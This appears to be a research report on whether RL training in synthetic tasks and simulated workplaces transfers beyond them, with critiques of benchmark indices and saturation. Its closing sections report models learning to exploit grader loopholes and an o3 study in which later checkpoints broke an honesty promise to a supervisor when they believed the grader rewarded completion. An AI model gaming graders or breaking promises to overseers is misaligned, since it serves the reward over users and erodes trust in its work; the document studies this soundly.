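Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. They calculate each benchmark's gain as a share of its starting score and average these shares within each group. The index is the average for a non-mathematics group divided by the average for mathematics, times 100. It gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. The RL model's reported index for other reasoning is 79.6, but without ACPBench it would be about 15. A second SFT model has the highest index in the controlled comparison, 741.5, because it hardly improved at mathematics and the index divides by that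 small gain. A developer should therefore look at the separate gains before relying on the index.

The abstract of the later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether a model trains on its own answers, not to RL itself. Gains from supervised training on the model's own answers also transferred. This agrees with the ScaleLogic results, where imitating proofs from another source badly damaged the model. So a failure to transfer after SFT may be due to the source of the solutions, and the same tasks might work better with another training method.

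### Tests that cannot have leaked

A developer can rule out copied test items by using a private benchmark. But Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones of similar age. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can't rank them reliably. They measured this with

S = exp(−R²),

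where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. S is 1 when the two scores are equal. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an S of at least 0.7.

This is weak evidence about private benchmarks, because only four of the 60 were private. The results also depend on how the formula counts test items. The main analysis uses the square root of their number, which makes the standard errors much larger. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (there were five), although their ranking changed much less.

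A private benchmark can saturate even if none of its items have leaked. Models may have mastered the task, or developers who know the benchmark's format and subject may have trained them on similar problems. Keeping the items private therefore protects well against memorised answers but much less well against practice on the same type of task.

An open problem has no known answer that could have leaked into the training data. AI systems solved a number of these problems in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics. Recalling an answer can't explain such a result, though the model may have combined recalled methods in a new way.

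These successes show real competence, but they don't show how much each kind of training contributed to it, because the strongest models have learned from web text, human solutions, synthetic tasks and many kinds of RL. To find out how much the synthetic tasks contributed, a developer would have to train a second model without them and give both models the same open problems and the same number of attempts. This would be expensive, and for most models it would also be uninformative, because neither version would solve any of the problems.

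### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026 it compared six models on its own work and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard, including the two at the top of the index.

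Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of the same project in *We tried to automate Epoch* and suggest why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them the way schools prepare students for a standardised exam. Real work also requires a model to find the relevant context and use several tools. Combining more benchmarks into an index doesn't correct for any of this if most of them leave out the same parts of the work.

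Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that earlier round with an average score of 65%. Such scores are imprecise because the round used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Even with many more tasks, an average can hide a weakness in one kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering.

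Epoch's overall index can also hide such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on that index but three points behind on Epoch's software engineering index. A developer who wants to know whether synthetic tasks helped with a particular job should therefore collect real examples of that job, test the model on them before and after training, and have people grade the results without knowing which version produced them.

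## Agents trained in simulated workplaces and websites

Some developers try to narrow the gap between benchmark scores and real work by training agents in simulated jobs. The agent reads a request, looks things up and changes records, often over dozens of steps, and a grader scores the result. Such a simulation has many more parts than a puzzle generator, so a model has more to overfit to.

### The parts of an environment

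Corecraft, the simulated computer-parts shop, contains more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products, support tickets and company policies. The agent reads and changes them with 23 tools, such as a product search and a function that processes returns. Each attempt runs in a separate copy of the shop, so a refund in one attempt doesn't affect the others.

When the agent finishes, a language model compares its final response with a list of criteria written by experts. For example, the response might have to point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. The reward is the share of criteria the response meets, but in tests the agent passes a task only if its response meets all of them.

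In other environments, a program checks the final state, such as whether a file contains the right entries. Some also have a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. The model being trained can overfit to any of these parts.

| Part | What a model might learn that works only there | A change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The names, arguments and limits of these particular tools | Equivalent tools with other names, arguments and limits |
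| Simulated user | How this user phrases requests and when it reveals information | A different model, or a person, as the user |
| Records and rules | This company's products and refund policy | The same job at another company |
| Task templates | The usual order of steps | New tasks written by other people |
| Grader | Wording that this judge accepts, or parts of the job it never checks | A second grader, or an inspection of the final state |

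One of Corecraft's search tools returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate whether there are more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 once received exactly ten orders and treated the list as complete. Training could teach a model to check for more results whenever a list might be cut off, which is useful almost anywhere. It could also teach the model to check only after receiving exactly ten results, which would fail with a tool that has a limit of 25.

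Held-out tasks can't show which of these two lessons the model learned, because they use the same tool as the training tasks. Surge AI, which made Corecraft, treats the gap between the held-out gain and the external gains as a sign of overfitting. The gap is only a rough guide, since a point on one test may be much harder to gain than a point on another.

### How far the Corecraft gains reach

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. Its score on 150 held-out tasks rose by 11.39 points. With so few tasks, that gain is about 2.1 standard errors if we treat the scores before and after training as independent.

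Two of the gains on outside benchmarks are weak evidence that the model learned a broadly transferable skill. The model gained 4.5 points on BFCL Parallel, which requires several function calls at once, but it had already scored 91.0% on that benchmark before training. It also gained 7.4 points on τ²-Bench Retail, whose subject is very close to Corecraft's.

The best evidence of broad improvement comes from Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks, such as managing servers and grading students' assignments, that use 32 applications and 604 tools. After training, the model's average score over three test runs rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. Toolathlon checks the result of the agent's actions, so more polished replies can't explain this gain. But all three runs tested the same trained model, so they don't show how large the gain would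 be if the training were repeated.

Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of their environment. They trained in only one environment, so they have no evidence that a less realistic one would have done worse. They also report that the Toolathlon gains were broadest in categories with the same structure as Corecraft's tasks, but their breakdown by category gives scores only for the trained model, so readers can't check where it improved.

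### Training on synthetic agent tasks alone

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, tested whether an agent can learn something useful elsewhere from environments that another agent built. The building agent worked as follows:

1. It took a type of task, such as planning a trip, and collected relevant data from the web in a database.
2. It wrote tools for using the data, such as one that lists the hotels in a city.
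3. It wrote a simple task, a program that solves the task with those tools, and another program that checks the answer.
4. It made the task harder in stages and added tools where necessary.

In one of the resulting tasks, the agent has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much it can spend on meals and tickets that day. A valid plan is hard to find but easy to check. The developers kept only tasks that their model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

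They then took an SFT checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.2 and trained it by RL on these tasks alone, with thinking turned off, to exclude the effects of other RL data and longer reasoning. Turning thinking off was a sensible precaution, because thinking adds 3.1 points to the finished model's score on τ²-Bench, 7.3 on MCP-Universe and 11.5 on MCP-Mark. In the last two benchmarks, agents operate external software, such as web browsers.

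Scores on all three benchmarks rose substantially during training, although the developers published these gains only as a graph. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, showed no improvement on these benchmarks after RL on only search and coding agent tasks. This suggests that successful RL on agent tasks isn't enough by itself to raise these scores. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wasn't a matched control, so something else about its training could explain the difference.

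Even with thinking turned off, longer reasoning could still explain the gains. The ScaleLogic model learned to write much longer visible answers with thinking off, and an agent can also take more steps. Comparing the number of tokens and steps before and after training would show whether this happened. Familiarity with tool calls is another possible explanation, since the synthetic tasks and all three benchmarks give the agent a list of unfamiliar functions to call.

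### Generated websites, with and without repairs

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, the August 2026 study of generated websites, includes a comparison closer to a control run. When a language model writes a whole website, some links lead nowhere and some forms have no submit button. Only 48.6% of the tasks on such sites could be completed, compared with 94.8% after automatic checks and repairs. The researchers trained the same small network on both kinds of site and tested it on three external benchmarks. The network has fewer than 10 million parameters and only chooses among the actions available on a page, so the results may not apply to language models.

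| Benchmark | Trained on unrepaired sites | Trained on repaired sites | Difference | Difference as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (180 tasks) | 12.4% | 18.6% | 6.2 points | 50% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 43.8% | 14.2 points | 48% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 55.4% | 16.5 points | 42% |

Scores rose by the most points on WebShop and MiniWoB++, the two benchmarks most like the training sites, but the relative gain was slightly larger on WebArena. The larger point gains may therefore reflect easier tests as much as closer resemblance to the training sites. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to measure resemblance independently of the scores.

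Some of the improvement came from rewards for partial progress. With repaired sites and a reward only for finishing the task, the scores were 14.7%, 37.2% and 48.5%. The comparison is good evidence that training on working websites helps more than training on broken ones, but it doesn't include an untrained network, so it can't show how much either kind of training helped.

### One claim, step by step

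Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, on office tasks that generally take at least 25 to 40 rounds of tool calls. A program graded the final state of each task. The trained model scored 17.3 points higher than the starting model on held-out tasks. On outside benchmarks, it scored 9.6 points higher on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4. Surge AI, which makes training environments and so has an interest in the result, concluded that the training had generalised beyond its own tasks.

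The table compares the company's published account with the checks that would exclude the rival explanations.

| Check | Described | Not described |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | No shared tasks; no use of the benchmarks to tune settings, choose checkpoints or design rewards | A search for near copies; how closely the training tasks follow Toolathlon |
| Measurement | The same numerical precision and software for all versions of the Qwen model | Repeated training runs |
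| Control runs | SFT only and RL only | A format-only or random reward; equally long training on unrelated tasks |
| New or existing ability | Scores for one attempt and for four | Many more attempts by the starting model; the source of the SFT examples |
| Distance | Held-out tasks and three external benchmarks | The same tasks with a different interface |

The overlap check leaves the most doubt about Toolathlon. Surge AI calls its training collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", which suggests that its designers had the benchmark in mind. If they imitated the benchmark's applications or style of grading, even without copying any tasks, the 9.6-point gain falls somewhere between a result on held-out tasks from the collection and evidence of transfer. The gains on the other two benchmarks are better evidence of transfer, but they were smaller.

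Chance could also account for part of the Toolathlon gain. If both scores were near 40% and the model had made one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.7 points. Repeated attempts and a task-by-task comparison would reduce the standard error. Chance is a less likely explanation because all three external scores rose and the company reports that it did not use them to choose a checkpoint.

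Comparing the SFT-only and RL-only models can show which stage of training mattered, but not which training content did. When only complete success was rewarded, the model earned at least one reward in four attempts on 16.8% of the training tasks. Partial credit raised this to 82.7%, which explains why the model could learn from these tasks but doesn't show what it learned.

Another serious possibility is that training elicited an ability the starting model mostly had already. In one held-out task, the agent had to read four reports and write a list of changes to a library catalogue. The starting model and the SFT-only model both gathered the right evidence, but only the fully trained model wrote the file.

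Surge AI announced that it would follow up with a full technical paper, including detailed ablations (control runs). A particularly useful ablation would keep the same tools, grader and length of training but use tasks that need only one tool call. If that run still produced most of the gain on outside benchmarks, little of the gain could be attributed to the long office tasks.

The published account supports the claim that this training made this model better at using tools, probably including tools it had not trained with. It does not show that the office tasks taught planning, that the gain would hold with a different interface, or that a buyer's own model would improve as much.

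### Harder tasks and unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters separately in five environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

Training on easy tasks helped greatly with hard tasks in the same environment. The 7B model's score on hard WebShop tasks, for example, rose from 17.4% to 77.5% after training only on easy ones. Transfer to other environments was much weaker. On average, the two models gained 51 and 41 points in the environment they trained in, but only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four. Of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 rose and 12 fell.

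Both environments require writing good search queries, which plausibly explains some of the transfer. After training on SearchQA, the 7B model scored 18.5 points higher on WebShop. In the example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained model searched for the important details and picked the right product.

In the worst case, training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI's interface lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. But the list can't always be harmful, because the 3B model also trained with it and its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4%.

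A student project at Stanford tested this explanation by training a 3B model on BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with only general examples of actions. Success on BabyAI rose from 27.3% to about 32% in both cases. Success on ALFWorld stayed at 1.3% after training, with or without the list. The students concluded that the list was not the cause.

Their ALFWorld result is weak evidence, because 1.3% is one game in 80 and the score had almost no room to fall. Training also helped much less on BabyAI than it had for Xi and colleagues, and the students did not test the 7B model or WebShop, where the largest loss occurred. Their test of removing the list from BabyAI is more informative. The model trained with the list lost 4.8 points and the model trained without it lost 4.2, so at least in this model, training with the list did not make it much more dependent on the list.

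### Environment features that preserve wider performance

Liu, Guan and colleagues reported less favourable results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (January 2026). They used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the others. In environments not used for RL, 16 of 18 scores fell. The model had already had some practice in most of the test environments, so it had more to forget than the models that Xi and colleagues used.

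They looked for features of the training environment that were associated with smaller losses. The two that stood out were the amount of text the agent must read at each step and the number of steps it needs. They counted a failed attempt as 50 steps, so the number of steps also reflects how often the model fails. For the last column, they ranked the training environments by the model's score on each test environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better.

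| Training environment | Average characters per observation | Average steps | Total of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box to a target on a grid) | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved performance elsewhere better than training on the simulated household did, so realism did not predict the result. This is only weak evidence against the view that Corecraft's training transfers because of its realism, since all four environments are far simpler than a workplace. With only four environments, Liu and colleagues also can't separate the effects of the two features from those of other differences between the environments.

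They therefore tested directly whether the amount of text mattered. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task or the reward. Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, three were lower and one was unchanged, with an average improvement of 2.8 points. This is reasonable evidence that a model depends less on one interface if it has to pick out the relevant information during training. But 14 of the 15 scores were still below the starting model's, so the extra text reduced the losses from training without producing positive transfer.

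Reasoning step by step made a larger difference in some cases. After training on ALFWorld, a model that reasoned before each action scored 30.5% on WebShop, while one that was trained and tested without reasoning scored 1.0%. Their gains on ALFWorld were much closer, at 60.6 and 51.3 points, so held-out ALFWorld tasks would have shown little of the gap on WebShop. DeepSeek's agent improved on external benchmarks without step-by-step reasoning, but it was a much stronger model and trained in 1,827 environments instead of one.

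Training in several environments doesn't automatically remove the problem. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on TextCraft and then on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 23.0%. The order also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Developers should therefore test the model after adding each environment, using environments kept out of training.

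### What the agent carries over

Even a solid gain on an unfamiliar environment leaves open what the agent learned. Surge AI's description of its trained model suggests several possibilities.

Some of the gain may come from learning to finish the task. On Toolathlon's office tasks, the starting model scored 0.0% and the trained model 16.5%. The other models that Surge AI examined often kept reading files and drafting scripts without producing the required output. A model that learns to deliver a result will score higher on any benchmark that checks the final state. This habit is also useful in real work, but it is different from understanding spreadsheets better. Testing the starting model with more steps and an instruction to write its output before stopping would show how much of the gain comes from the habit.

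The trained model also began to call several tools at once when the calls didn't depend on each other. On long tasks this saves space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with. In Corecraft, the model gained 4.5 points on the test of parallel calls and 2.0 on the test of single calls, as we would expect if it had learned to do this. A developer can test this explanation by allowing only one call per turn. If the gain disappears, it came mainly from parallel calls.

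A less interesting possibility is that the model only learned to write tool calls correctly. A model that often misspells an argument or leaves out a bracket will improve in every environment with the same call format once it stops making those errors. Comparing the share of invalid calls before and after training gives a first indication. For a stronger test, the developer can use software that prevents invalid calls, and then compare the model before and after training again. Renaming the tools and changing the call layout would also show whether the gain depends on the format.

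The agent might also have learned to work out what a grader checks and to satisfy it. Every training environment and benchmark has a grader, so a model that gets better at this can improve its scores on both, whatever the subject of the tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learn to exploit loopholes in their training environments without being told to.

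### Measuring whether a model serves its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is usually invisible because, when the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model that simply does the job.

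Højmark and colleagues separate the influence of a grader's preference from that of company leadership by changing what the model believes each one wants. They fine-tune two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set might describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that values honesty, while the other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies then face the same choice, and the difference in their choices shows how much the grader's preference matters. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and adjust their answers.

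The method was applied to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
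|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A later model might simply absorb the documents more thoroughly, so Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader. Better absorption is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

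### Why variety supports two explanations

Developers often cite the variety of their environments as a reason to expect a general skill. Variety does favor strategies that work everywhere over shortcuts that work in only one environment. If a model trains for 1,200 steps in a single environment, a shortcut specific to that environment can earn rewards at every step. If the developer divides the steps equally among 100 environments, the same shortcut can earn rewards at only 12 steps, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn them at all 1,200. Strategies that work everywhere include checking whether a list is complete, but they also include working out what the grader rewards.

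*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) develops a mathematical theory which predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly showed that reasoning about reward can come to dominate, even if it is rare at first, when the training is diverse enough. As one reader noted in a comment on *Physics of RL*, this depends on whether what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. Whether diverse training favours a real skill depends on the same condition.

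The o3 experiments fit the theory but don't test it directly, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one training run and did not change how varied the training was. A developer could test the theory directly by training copies of one model for equally long in, say, 1, 10 and 100 environments, and measuring reward-seeking in each copy.

More variety should therefore raise external scores whether the model learns a skill, becomes a better reward-seeker, or both. More benchmarks of the usual kind won't tell these apart, because each has a grader that the model can try to satisfy. Telling them apart requires a task in which the grader doesn't check something the user asked for.

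Suppose a customer asks an agent to correct an address and confirm the change by email. The developer makes two copies of the model from before the workplace training and two from after it. In each pair, the developer uses invented documents to convince one copy that graders check both the address and the email, and the other that they check only the email. The developer then records how often each copy corrects the address.

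| Belief about the grader | Before training | After training, if it taught the skill | After training, if it taught reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| It checks the address | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| It ignores the address | 50% | 80% | 50% |

These figures are invented, and a real model would probably fall between the last two columns. Only the second row distinguishes the explanations. An ordinary benchmark resembles the first row, where both kinds of model gain 30 points.
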